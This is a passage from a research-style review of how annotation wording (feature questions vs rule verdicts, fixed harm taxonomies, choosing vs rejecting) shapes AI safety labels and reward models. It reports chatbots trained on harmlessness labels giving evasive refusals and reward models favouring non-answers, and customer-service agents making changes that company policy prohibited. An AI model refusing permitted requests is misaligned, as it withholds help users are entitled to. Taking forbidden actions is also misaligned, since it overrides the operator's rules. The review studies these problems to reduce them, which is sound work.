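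The vagueness of some features probably matters too, because a higher threshold changes verdicts only on items that leave room for doubt. "Large", "high" and "significant" have no fixed cut-off, and a dog that is large in general may not be too large for an apartment. But vagueness alone can't explain why the errors lean one way. The team also tested a third version of the task, in which annotators again answered only the questions about features but learned the purpose, such as identifying dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". Their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones in every setting, and for meals and pets, the extra context made no significant difference to the factual labels.

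People may also read exceptions into a rule. A careful annotator who is asked whether a shirt has a graphic should say yes even if the graphic is a tiny logo, but one who is asked whether the shirt breaks the dress code may reasonably decide that the code's author didn't mean logos. Annotators in the normative version marked individual features less often, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because they marked features as reasons for their verdict and had little reason to mark a logo they thought was allowed. Writing the exceptions into the rule would help separate this kind of interpretation from leniency. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) does this in a rubric for chatbot transcripts, which exempts cautious, safety-oriented explanations of harmful topics and counts a violation only if the chatbot clearly broke a norm "in a meaningful way".

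The formula that combines the features may explain part of the gap. If any one of three features breaks the rule, each question is another chance to record a violation by mistake. Suppose an item has none of the features, and an annotator wrongly answers yes to each question 5% of the time, independently. The chance of at least one wrong yes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single question about the rule with the same error rate. This can't explain the whole gap, because people also reported fewer of the individual features when they were judging the rule.

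Splitting a judgment into factual questions can also make the result more lenient if a flag requires a yes to every question. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.2 label 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. It flagged 30.2% of them when asked a single overall question. The share was 21.8% when it was asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, and a comment was flagged only if both answers were yes.

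Checks on smaller samples of items gave little support to two other explanations. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. The first result contrasts with the large effect of "allow" versus "forbid" in the 1941 survey experiment, perhaps because these annotators had a written rule in front of them.

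### One standard or the annotator's own

An annotator who is asked about hate speech also has to know whose idea of it to apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they all apply one written standard.

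They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 tweets. The tweets came from the collection that Kern and colleagues later used, and earlier annotators had split two to one on each one. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second had to set aside their feelings and decide whether each post met the criteria in a detailed set of guidelines. The third received a similar instruction, but only a one-sentence definition of hate speech.

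| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| One standard, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| One standard, one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, while people given the short definition disagreed about as much as those giving their own opinions. A developer who defines each category of harm in a single line may therefore be collecting personal views and mistaking them for applications of a policy.

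The case for a single standard is strongest when someone has to enforce it. A platform needs models that apply its content policy, and its users need similar posts to get similar treatment. Röttger and colleagues add that under a single standard, disagreement helps with quality control, because it means either an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. Outsiders can also read a written standard and object to it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, which would make a disputed label easier to trace to a guideline.

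Annotators can consistently apply a bad definition, however, so their agreement doesn't make a standard right. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies in rich Western countries impose their social categories on annotators elsewhere, who seldom have a way to challenge them. A prescriptive form can hide that conflict by instructing annotators to leave out their own views.

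Descriptive guidelines preserve disagreement between annotators. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which people from eight countries all regarded support for mass murder as very harmful but differed widely over sexually explicit language. Someone deciding how a chatbot should behave in several countries would want to know that. But representing the range of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of suitable annotators, and taking a majority vote then discards the disagreement they were recruited to reveal. Minority opinions are also hard to distinguish from mistakes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts disagreements over the safety of AI replies into failures to follow the task, unclear policy and differing values. An annotator fails to follow the task, for example, by labelling a safe reply as unsafe because the user's request was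 unsafe. Better instructions might fix that, but they won't settle a disagreement about sexual content.

Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general and recommend choosing the one that suits the purpose of the data. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that this choice doesn't cover the distinction they draw, because under both kinds of guidelines annotators decide what a post is, not whether it violates a policy. Deciding whether a post "meets the criteria for hate speech" is close to applying a rule, so the boundary is less sharp than they suggest. Still, even with an agreed definition, a team can get different flag rates depending on whether it asks annotators to recognise hate speech or to decide whether a post breaks a rule.

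### Rules applied to AI outputs

In a direct test on chatbots, one group of annotators would judge whether certain features are present in a set of replies, and another group would judge whether the same replies break the rule. Recent experiments on AI outputs are less direct and mostly use language models instead of human annotators.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, used a language model to record features of requests and replies, such as whether a user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the chatbot refused. Eight fixed rules turned these features into verdicts, and a ranking of the verdicts produced preference labels. The same model, given a description of the rules, also judged the replies directly. The two methods gave the same preference for 350 of 443 pairs of replies and opposite preferences for the other 93 (21%),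 so the choice of method sometimes determined which reply won. The result doesn't show which method was right.

Under these rules, one wrongly recorded feature is enough to reverse a preference. Suppose a student asks a conceptual question about chemical weapons for a history essay. A useful answer counts as "helpful compliance", the best verdict, and a refusal counts as unjustified. If the model wrongly records that the student asked for step-by-step instructions, the useful answer becomes "harmful compliance", the worst verdict, and the refusal becomes justified. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's features with the most common answer from six human raters on 182 requests. The model wrongly detected a demand for step-by-step instructions 43 times and never missed one. Such errors on sensitive topics would make a chatbot trained on the labels more likely to refuse.

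Asking a language model directly whether an output breaks a rule doesn't reliably reproduce human leniency either. In *PROBE* (2026), two authors labelled 208 cases in which one of four written policies applied to an AI agent, a system that can act through software tools. They agreed on all but one case and found violations in 20% of the rest. A language model judge found violations in 77% of those same cases, with 121 false alarms and four misses. The difference was smaller in *The Culture Within* (2026), where human annotators considered 59% of replies consistent with a documented cultural norm and two model judges accepted about 49%.

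Sometimes a factual check does better than a direct verdict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied customer-service agents that could change airline bookings and retail orders. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which an agent had made a change that company policy prohibited, such as cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. A model judge passed at least 10 of them, even when given the policy. A stronger judge passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the episodes the agents had handled correctly.

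A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. Both facts were clear-cut, unlike the size of a dog or the sugar in a meal. But the program took the first fact from the benchmark's answer key, so somebody had already applied the policy to each task.

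## Harm categories for generated images, and what annotators wrote outside them

A form that asks about features or rules may still leave out some harms. Researchers can look for missing harms by letting annotators write comments and comparing the comments with the form's categories. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) did this with AI-generated images.

The team used 1,000 pairs, each consisting of an image and the text prompt used to generate it. The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people tried to make image generators produce harmful images from innocent-looking prompts. The team recruited 637 annotators through Prolific, spread about evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each annotator rated about 50 pairs, so each pair received about 32 ratings.

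*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same data collection in more detail. Five annotators trained in safety policy had already judged each pair for the challenge, and the team favored pairs that people had disagreed about. For 366 of the 1,000 pairs, the person who submitted the image had called it unsafe and all five trained annotators had called it safe. As with the disputed tweets that Kern and colleagues chose, this selection probably makes the gaps in the taxonomy look larger than they are for everyday images.

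### Boxes to tick and space to write

Annotators first rated how harmful or offensive they found the image, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", and then how harmful other people would find it. Next they said why it might be harmful, for which the preprint of *Just a strange pic* (2025) lists these options: violent and graphic content, sexually explicit content, stereotypes or hate, other harmful content, not having understood the image, and no harm. At the end, they could comment on anything their answers had not covered.

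The form therefore had a category for harms that fit none of the others, and anyone who chose it had to explain the harm in a text box. Annotators did this 1,723 times, in about 5% of their ratings. Wang and colleagues analysed the 5,372 optional comments, which accompanied 16.8% of ratings.

The researchers read the comments image by image, starting with the images that had the most, and grouped them into themes as they read. This method is good for discovering what annotators care about, but it gives little idea of how common each concern is. The only evidence of that is a handful of word counts.

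Annotators mentioned fear more than any other emotion, using words such as "scary" 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions were about images they had marked as violent, but the second-largest group was about images they had marked as not harmful. Sadness came up 62 times, and one annotator described an image of emaciated people as "more sad than harmful", a distinction that annotators cannot record on a harm scale. But even if each mention of fear came from a different comment, these mentions would account for only about 4% of the comments and less than 1% of all ratings. Counting words will also have missed people who expressed fear in other ways.

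Another 168 comments expressed confusion. The taxonomy partly covered this reaction, since the form had an option for annotators who didn't understand an image. But someone can understand an image well enough to rate it and still find it unsettling, which seems to be true of the annotator who wrote "just a strange pic", the comment that gave the paper its title.

Annotators disagreed about distorted faces and bodies. One wrote that an image was not harmful because the man merely had "a bit of a distorted face", while another took a distorted face in a different image as a sign of pain. Wang and colleagues note that this happened although the task gave no instructions about image quality. However, according to Rastogi and colleagues, annotators first completed a tutorial with examples of quality problems, and those who were unsure whether an image was harmful could give poor quality as the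 reason. The form may have helped draw their attention to quality.

People rating text also sometimes apply criteria they weren't given. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) asked 57 people to judge AI answers that a second model had rewritten to remove harm. The criteria included fairness and relevance but not grammar, yet participants marked answers down for small grammatical errors.

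If some annotators treat distortion as harm, safety comparisons between image generators could be misleading. Suppose two generators produce equally safe content, but one draws faces badly. That generator will get a worse safety score, and the developer may tighten its content filter instead of improving how it draws faces. None of the image data compares generators in this way, so it is unknown whether this would reverse a real ranking.

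Annotators also judged the prompts, despite instructions to focus on the image. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is," one wrote. The form had only one set of questions for each pair, so annotators could separate the two judgments only in a comment, and ratings without a comment may reflect either one. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 annotators gave violence as a reason. Annotators could tick that box whether they thought they were looking at blood, as some commenters did, or knew it was paint but expected viewers to mistake it for blood, as others did.

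Some annotators wrote favorable comments, describing images as funny, "beautiful" or "cute". The closest fixed answer was "not harmful", which was also the expected answer for a plain photo of an Irish dog that the team used as an attention check. The fixed questions therefore let annotators report harm but not praise, whatever they thought of the images.

Wang and colleagues observe that commenters often concentrated on nudity and passed over stereotypes or violence in the same image, possibly because nudity is easier to recognise. They suggest asking for a primary and a secondary label. As a group, though, annotators sometimes marked both harms. An image of a secretary sitting on a table received 19 marks for sexual content and 18 for stereotyping.

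### Who wrote the comments

A third of the annotators (213) left no comment, while 90 commented on more than 20 images each. Those 90 people, 14% of annotators, must have written at least 1,890 comments, or 35% of all comments. A theme that appears in many comments may therefore reflect the concerns of a minority who commented often.

Annotators were also more likely to comment on an image if they had marked it as harmful. According to the preprint, they added comments to 20 to 23% of ratings that named violence, sexual content or stereotypes, but to only 13% of those that used the "other" category. Annotators who chose "other" already had to write one explanation, and few may have wanted to write a second, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean that unlisted harms need less explanation.

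The team's quality checks may also have affected the sample. Rastogi and colleagues manually reviewed annotators who showed signs of low effort, such as leaving fewer than two comments or choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times. By majority vote, the trained annotators had called only 24% of the pairs unsafe, so someone who always agreed with them would have rated about 38 of 50 images harmless and been flagged for review. The reviewers looked at other evidence before excluding anyone, but thoughtful comments could count in an annotator's favor, so the checks may have removed some conscientious people who saw little harm and had little to say.

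### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Annotators answered the two harm questions differently for the same images. 79% of annotators gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, 11% did the reverse, and the rest gave equal scores. About a quarter of annotators scored harm to others more than half a point higher on average, while only two had a gap that large in the opposite direction.

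Wang and colleagues report these averages, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

The groups appeared to disagree more when annotators rated harm to themselves than when they rated harm to others. Black annotators scored harm to themselves 0.39 points higher than White annotators did, but harm to others only 0.19 points higher. The gap between women and men was 0.21 points for harm to themselves and 0.08 for harm to others. A developer could conclude that an annotator's background matters a good deal or hardly at all, depending on whether they asked only about harm to the annotator or only about harm to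 others.

Stronger personal reactions to images of people like themselves probably don't explain why women and non-White annotators judged images differently from men and White annotators. The researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images from the comparison between women and men, and 200 images related to race or nationality from the comparison between White and non-White annotators. Neither difference changed much.

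The form also let annotators decide who "others" were, so they might have thought of the general public, their own families or the people in the image. One prompt invoked a racial slur for Black people. Every Black annotator who rated the resulting image labelled it safe, and everyone else labelled it unsafe. If the non-Black annotators were trying to protect Black viewers, they misjudged what the Black annotators in this study would consider unsafe.

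Agreement among annotators was higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to self (0.568), although Wang and colleagues write the reverse and find it unsurprising. Differences between groups were also smaller on the question about harm to others, which suggests that people agree more about what might offend others than about what offends them. Annotators always answered the two questions together and in the same order, so some may have given different answers because they assumed that two questions called for two answers. Asking each question of a separate group would show how much of the gap remains.

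### Whether the guidelines changed the flags

Wang and colleagues also claim in their abstract that guidelines influence which images annotators flag. This is plausible, given the experiments on tweets and dress codes, but their study doesn't test it, because all 637 people had the same instructions, questions and options. The comments show considerations that the taxonomy left out, but not how many images annotators would have flagged with a different taxonomy.

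The evidence comes from GPT-4o, a language model used to look for six kinds of moral concern in text, including care for others, equality and purity, which is closely connected with disgust. It found moral language in 24.4% of the annotators' comments, 7.0% of the image prompts and none of the instructions. If those figures are right, annotators raised moral concerns that their instructions didn't mention. That supports the view that people go beyond their guidelines and, if anything, counts against the claim that guidelines direct their judgment.

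The figures may be wrong because the model was poor at labelling text. On 5,000 Reddit comments that trained annotators had labelled, its F1 score ranged from 0.24 for purity to 0.54 for care. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. For purity, precision was 0.31 and recall was 0.20.

Images whose comments mentioned care, equality or purity also had higher harm scores. But someone who has just rated an image as very harmful is likely to explain the rating in moral terms, so the correlation doesn't establish that moral concerns raised the score. It also isn't evidence of what would have happened under different guidelines.

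The trained annotators from the original challenge come closest to a comparison group. Rastogi and colleagues found that these annotators, by majority vote, missed many images that the new annotators considered biased, but did better on sexual and violent images. However, the two groups also differed in training, questions and answer scales, and nobody recorded the trained group's age, gender or ethnicity, so any of these could explain the result.

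A direct test would randomly give half the annotators the existing form and the other half a form with one more category, such as "disturbing or badly distorted". The effect on the total number of flags is hard to predict. Annotators might use the new category to flag images they now pass as harmless, or they might use it only for images they now mark as violent. The comments include examples of both.

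### New categories from the "Other" box

The obvious way to handle harms that a taxonomy leaves out is to add an "Other" category, and the chip company Nvidia included one in its Aegis datasets. For the first dataset, described in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), a team of 12 annotators labeled about 26,000 prompts and conversations with a chatbot. The taxonomy had 12 named harms, such as violence, harassment and criminal planning, along with "Safe", "Needs Caution" for unclear cases, and "Other". Annotators who thought a text was harmful in a way the list did not cover had to choose "Other" and write their own category.

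From these answers the team derived nine more categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorised advice
- political campaigning and misinformation
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- economic harm
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware and security

Annotators rarely used the "Other" box, which accounts for 132 of roughly 26,100 labels (0.5%) in the published breakdown. Ghosh and colleagues call the new categories sparse. If the 132 labels were spread evenly, each new category would have about 15 examples. "Other" was ten times as common on the form for generated images, which named only three kinds of harm, although the images, the annotators and the rules for choosing "Other" also differed.

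Low use of "Other" does not prove that a taxonomy is nearly complete. People are often reluctant to go beyond listed options, as the survey on the energy shortage showed. The Aegis annotators also had an easier option for texts that fitted nowhere, "Needs Caution", which they chose 3,461 times, 26 times as often as "Other". They may also have put some unlisted harms in the closest listed category. For example, the safety policy placed "financial crimes" under criminal planning, so annotators could have filed many cases of fraud there before anyone proposed a category for it.

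It is also hard to tell how many of the nine categories the annotators came up with themselves. Their instructions pointed them to examples of possible "Other" categories. In the follow-up paper, *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) explain that annotators could pick from a set of candidate harms not yet in the taxonomy or describe one in their own words. The team later sorted the free-text answers into standard categories. Some of the nine may therefore have begun as the designers' suggestions. The second paper's list replaces economic harm with manipulation but keeps the other eight categories. That overlap isn't independent confirmation, since both papers report the same total of 86,736 annotations.

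The nine extra categories seem to have been useful. *AEGIS2.0* reports that a moderation model separated safe from unsafe text better when its instructions included them alongside the original categories. The team attributes the improvement to test material on subjects such as phishing and malware, which the original list did not cover. Even a rarely used box can help identify a missing harm, provided somebody reads the answers and updates the list.

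The ambiguous "Needs Caution" label had a larger effect on the results. Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, on the same Aegis data, with one version treating "Needs Caution" as unsafe and the other treating it as safe. The two versions ranked unsafe text above safe text almost equally well on all three test sets, but their F1 scores, which also depend on how readily a model flags text, differed. The stricter version led by 0.85 to 0.76 on the team's own test set, but trailed by 0.68 to 0.77 on one from OpenAI and by 0.64 to 0.68 on a third.

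Designers can also replace a short list of reasons with separate questions about specific harms. In DICES, a dataset of safety judgments on chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, annotators could indicate, for example, whether the harm came from medical advice or from biased speech. Annotators have to consider each question in turn, so they should be less likely to overlook one problem because another is more obvious. But separate questions take longer to answer and give annotators more chances to report a problem by mistake. Wang and colleagues object that detailed labels like these rarely capture why an annotator sees harm or who might suffer it.

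### The case for a fixed list

Despite these gaps, developers have good reasons to keep a fixed taxonomy, and Wang and colleagues accept several of them. They present comments as a supplement to policy-based evaluation, which they say serves "essential regulatory and design purposes".

Results are much easier to compare when the categories stay the same over time and between systems. The original Llama Guard had a single category for violence and hate, so when Ghosh and colleagues compared its answers with OpenAI's labels, they had to merge five of OpenAI's categories into one. They based their taxonomy on categories that existing systems shared, partly to make evaluation simpler.

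Legal and policy duties often concern particular kinds of content. A company that must keep sexual material involving children off its service needs to count it separately from other disturbing content. Aegis has a category for this material, which received 66 labels, compared with 1,204 for other sexual content. If annotators had described those 66 cases in their own words, someone would have had to find them among thousands of comments. Categories also help the people whose requests a system blocks, because the system usually has to give them a reason, as *AEGIS2.0* points out.

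Fixed policies can also help annotators agree. On average, about four of the five trained annotators gave the same verdict on each image, even though the team had favored divisive cases. Among the 637 annotators who gave personal opinions, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24. These figures are not directly comparable, since the trained group chose between "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" while the others used a five-point scale. Better evidence comes from the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement on the same tweets.

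Open questions are also expensive. Each of the 637 annotators earned $22.50 for a session that lasted 37 minutes on average, for a total of about $14,300, or $14 per image. Five ratings of one image at the same rate would have cost a little over $2. Most of the difference comes from the number of annotators, but comments also take time to write and researchers have to read them.

A developer can find what a taxonomy misses without collecting comments on every item. Wang and colleagues suggest asking open questions selectively, or in a pilot before the main task. They also propose asking about distortion separately from its effect on perceived harm, so that a badly drawn face is not automatically counted as harmful. If a pilot reveals a new harm, the developer can add it to the taxonomy and report the flag rate with and without it, so that the rate without it stays comparable with earlier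 figures.

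## Choosing the better answer or the more harmful one

Annotators comparing two outputs may judge them differently depending on whether they are asked to pick the better one or the worse one. The two questions should be equivalent, since anyone who thinks A is better also thinks B is worse, and a developer can turn either answer into the same preference label. But Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, found that when one option had strong merits and strong faults and the other was ordinary in every respect, people tended to pick the mixed option whether he asked them to choose or to reject.

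In one of Shafir's eight problems, 170 students imagined serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A had an average income, average health, average working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also minor health problems, a lot of work-related travel and an extremely active social life. When Shafir asked which parent should get sole custody, 64% chose Parent B. When he asked other students which parent should be denied custody, 55% also chose Parent B. If the question made no difference, only about 36% would have denied Parent B custody, and the two figures would add up to about 100% instead of 119%.

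Shafir's explanation is that people give more weight to reasons that match the task, which he calls compatibility. When awarding custody, they look for merits, and Parent B's closeness to the child is a stronger reason than anything about Parent A. When denying it, they look for faults, and Parent A has no notable ones.

Chatbot replies can differ in the same way. One reply to a question about sleeping pills might be detailed and mostly accurate but careless about doses, while the other just recommends seeing a doctor. If annotators behaved like Shafir's students, most would pick the detailed reply whether the form asked for the better reply or the worse one. The formula that turns choices into scores would then rank the replies in opposite orders on the two forms. Applied to the custody figures, it puts Parent B about 0.58 points ahead of Parent A on the "award" question but about 0.20 points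 behind on the "deny" question, where 55% denied Parent B custody.

### How much of the effect survived

In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight problems with the original wording. They registered their predictions in advance, recruited 1,026 people through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each person either to choose or to reject. For the seven problems with two options, the table shows the sum of the share who chose the mixed option and the share who rejected it.

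| Problem | Original total | 2021 total |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | 119% | 102% |
| Holiday destination | 115% | 96% |
| University course | 110% | 95% |
| First pair of lotteries | 125% | 113% |
| Second pair of lotteries | 117% | 119% |
| Ice cream | 117% | 103% |
| Election candidate | 113% | 80% |

Only the two problems with pairs of lotteries reproduced the original result. The candidate problem and the eighth problem, which had three lotteries, showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. The other four showed no reliable effect. Averaged over all eight problems, the standardised difference between choosing and rejecting was 0.38 in the original study and about zero in the replication (−0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.03).

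An earlier project, Many Labs 2, gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, which lists replications of Shafir's study, records a small effect in the opposite direction.

Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, argue that the old descriptions no longer mean what they did. They asked people to rate the parents' traits from −5 to 5 and found that several of Parent A's supposedly neutral traits had become attractive. For example, people rated "average working hours" at about 2. Opinions of frequent work travel went from negative in the original study to neutral in 2017 and back to negative in 2022.

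Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions of the custody problem, choosing traits by their current ratings. In one, with 552 participants, 71% awarded custody to the mixed parent and 57% denied it, a total of 128%. In the other, with 564 participants, the total was 119%. The original wording had failed for them too when they tried it in 2021.

Both new studies were preregistered and their results are clear, so the effect is probably real under the right conditions. But the researchers had to adjust the options to produce it, and both studies used the same custody scenario. Nobody adjusts chatbot replies this way, and in an ordinary batch only some pairs will include both a reply with strong good and bad features and a bland one.

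### Random error when people reject

Another psychologist, Douglas Wedell, proposed a different explanation in 1997. He thought people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so any difference they see between the options counts for more when they choose. This explanation, known as accentuation, predicts that a popular mixed option will do better when people choose than when they reject, and that an unpopular one will do worse. Chandrashekar and colleagues found this pattern across their seven two-option problems, where the mixed lotteries were popular and the mixed candidate was not.

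Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, shows that random error could produce the same pattern. Suppose 70% of people prefer option A, and everyone asked to choose picks the option they prefer. If rejecting is harder and people make more mistakes, perhaps only 60% will keep A and 40% will reject it. The shares choosing and rejecting A then add up to 110%, although nobody has given extra weight to merits or faults. More generally, if mistakes lower the share keeping the popular option by *r* percentage points, its two shares add up to (100 + *r*)% and the other option's add up to (100 − *r*)%.

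Ganzach suspects that rejecting produced more errors in 2021 because Mechanical Turk workers put less effort into such tasks than Shafir's Princeton students. He infers this from other research on crowdworkers, not from a measure of effort in either study. If he is right, this matters for AI labelling because many annotators work through similar platforms.

Random error would damage preference labels less than the reversal Shafir described. It moves the shares towards 50% but not past it, so the better output stays ahead, but by a smaller margin. In the example, A's lead falls from about 0.85 points to 0.41. A form that asked for the worse reply would then need more labels to establish the same ranking.

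However, random error alone doesn't easily explain the results of the updated custody problem. Most people awarded custody to the mixed parent, so fewer than half should have denied that parent custody, with random mistakes only moving the share closer to 50%. Instead, 57% did, which is a little more than two standard errors above half if the two groups were about equal in size. Ganzach concludes that none of the studies using Shafir's design supports compatibility over accentuation, but his review does not cover the updated versions.

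The 2021 participants also rated each option from "very bad" to "very good" after making their decision. Ratings of the mixed option differed by at most 0.09 standard deviations between people asked to choose an option and people asked to reject one, even for the lotteries, where the two groups' decisions clearly differed. Separate ratings may therefore be less sensitive to this change of wording than a forced choice. However, everyone answered the same rating question, so the experiment did not test the effect of rewording that question too.

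### Reward models and the worst thing ever

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for a similar effect in reward models. They tested ten publicly available models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model scored possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

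A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The vocabularies of these models contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, and the team had the models score every one as an answer. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores differed a good deal between models, even those from the same developer. One model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words about violence. Another scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

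The team then compared the scores with published lists that rate words by how positive or negative they are. They measured how steeply a model's scores changed with the rating, separately for positive and negative words. A steep slope means the model gives very different scores to, for example, a pleasant word and a wonderful one. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

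| Question | Words with the steeper slope on average | Models showing this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | Positive | 8 of 10 |
| Best thing ever | Positive | 9 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | Negative | 5 of 10 |

Christian and colleagues see this as a framing effect like those in human judgment. It may partly reflect which answers are relevant. Comparing "joy" and "love" is useful because both are sensible answers to a question about the best thing ever, while there is little reason to decide which of two poor answers, such as "murder" and "traffic", is worse. The result for "worst" is also less consistent, as only half the models showed it.

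Christian and colleagues also suggest that asking annotators only for the better response may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses. If so, the usual question would make it harder to steer chatbots away from harm. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they reworded the question that the reward models saw as part of the item, not the question that annotators answered to produce the training data.

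With two responses, the usual formula treats "A is better" and "B is worse" as the same data point, so the question annotators are asked can affect the reward model only if it changes which response they pick. Christian and colleagues support the idea that a question can change people's picks with one of Shafir's original problems, a choice between two holiday destinations. In the 2021 replication, the total for that problem was 96%, so the effect had disappeared.

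The question matters more when annotators see several responses at once. If they pick the best of four, the developer learns that it beats the other three but not how those three compare, so a merely unhelpful reply and a dangerous one get the same label. Picking the worst of four identifies the dangerous reply, but not which of the others is best. Asking for both the best and the worst ranks five of the six possible pairs.

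Christian and colleagues have other evidence that reward models are weaker at the bottom of the scale. They compared the models' rankings of thousands of people, things and ideas with rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers had made about 1.8 million pairwise comparisons. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models scored 0.19 on the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 on the 100 they ranked lowest. That fits the conjecture, but the volunteers were answering the question "Which do you rank higher?", so their rankings could also be less reliable at the bottom.

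A developer could test the conjecture by giving the same pairs of replies to two random groups of annotators, asking one for the better reply and the other for the worse, and training a reward model on each set of labels. If the model trained on the "worse" labels separated bad replies more accurately, the wording of the question would be a good explanation.

Many tokens scored badly as answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question, while a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. When the team searched for longer answers with high scores, replies that stressed how subjective the question was also did well, especially for "worst". A reward model can evidently favor an answer that avoids the question, whether the question asks for the best or the worst.

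### Evasive answers in Anthropic's harmlessness data

Developers have sometimes asked annotators to pick the worse response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a project in which the AI company Anthropic did this. In the helpfulness half, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic then treated the other reply as the preferred one in training.

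The two halves used different conversations and had crowdworkers judge different qualities, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the better reply rather than the worse one. But the harmlessness half illustrates what can happen when raters are asked only which reply is worse.

Suppose someone asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. One reply says only that the chatbot can't help. The other advises against revenge, sympathises and explains how to make a formal complaint. Most people would call the second reply better. But an annotator looking for the more harmful reply has several sentences to examine in the second and nothing to object to in the first. Usefulness doesn't count when the question is only about harm, as with the harm-only form in the made-up comparison of two chatbots.

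Anthropic came to see this as a problem. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., December 2022) reports that the earlier chatbot often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper says this happened because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies.

For the new paper, Anthropic used a language model to produce the harmlessness labels for training, but crowdworkers still compared the finished chatbots. Anthropic now instructed them to prefer the less evasive reply when two replies were equally harmless. According to the paper, this is why the harmlessness scores of a chatbot trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless did not differ more. The second chatbot could no longer raise its score as much by refusing. Anthropic changed both the chatbots and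 the instructions between the two papers, so comparing scores across the papers would not show how much the new instructions affected them.

The new instruction is a tie-breaker, so annotators should count evasiveness against a reply but not accept more harm in exchange for usefulness. It works only if annotators are willing to call two replies equally harmless, because someone who always sees slightly more risk in the longer reply will keep choosing the refusal.

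Harmlessness training may also unintentionally teach reward models to penalise certain words regardless of context. Christian and colleagues found that some reward models gave very low scores to words for Black or gay people, even as answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever". They think these words probably appear too often in rejected training examples, but poor documentation of the training data makes this hard to check.

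Researchers now measure needless refusals separately. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 safe requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. It also contains 200 unsafe requests, so a chatbot can't do well overall by answering everything.

In 2025, OpenAI changed its training target with an approach it calls safe completions. It had previously trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. The new approach scores the reply, penalising unsafe content and otherwise rewarding the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows. A reply that gives general information but leaves out dangerous details can therefore score better than a refusal. In the example of the noisy neighbour, the advice about making a complaint would be rewarded.

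### Three questions about the same paths

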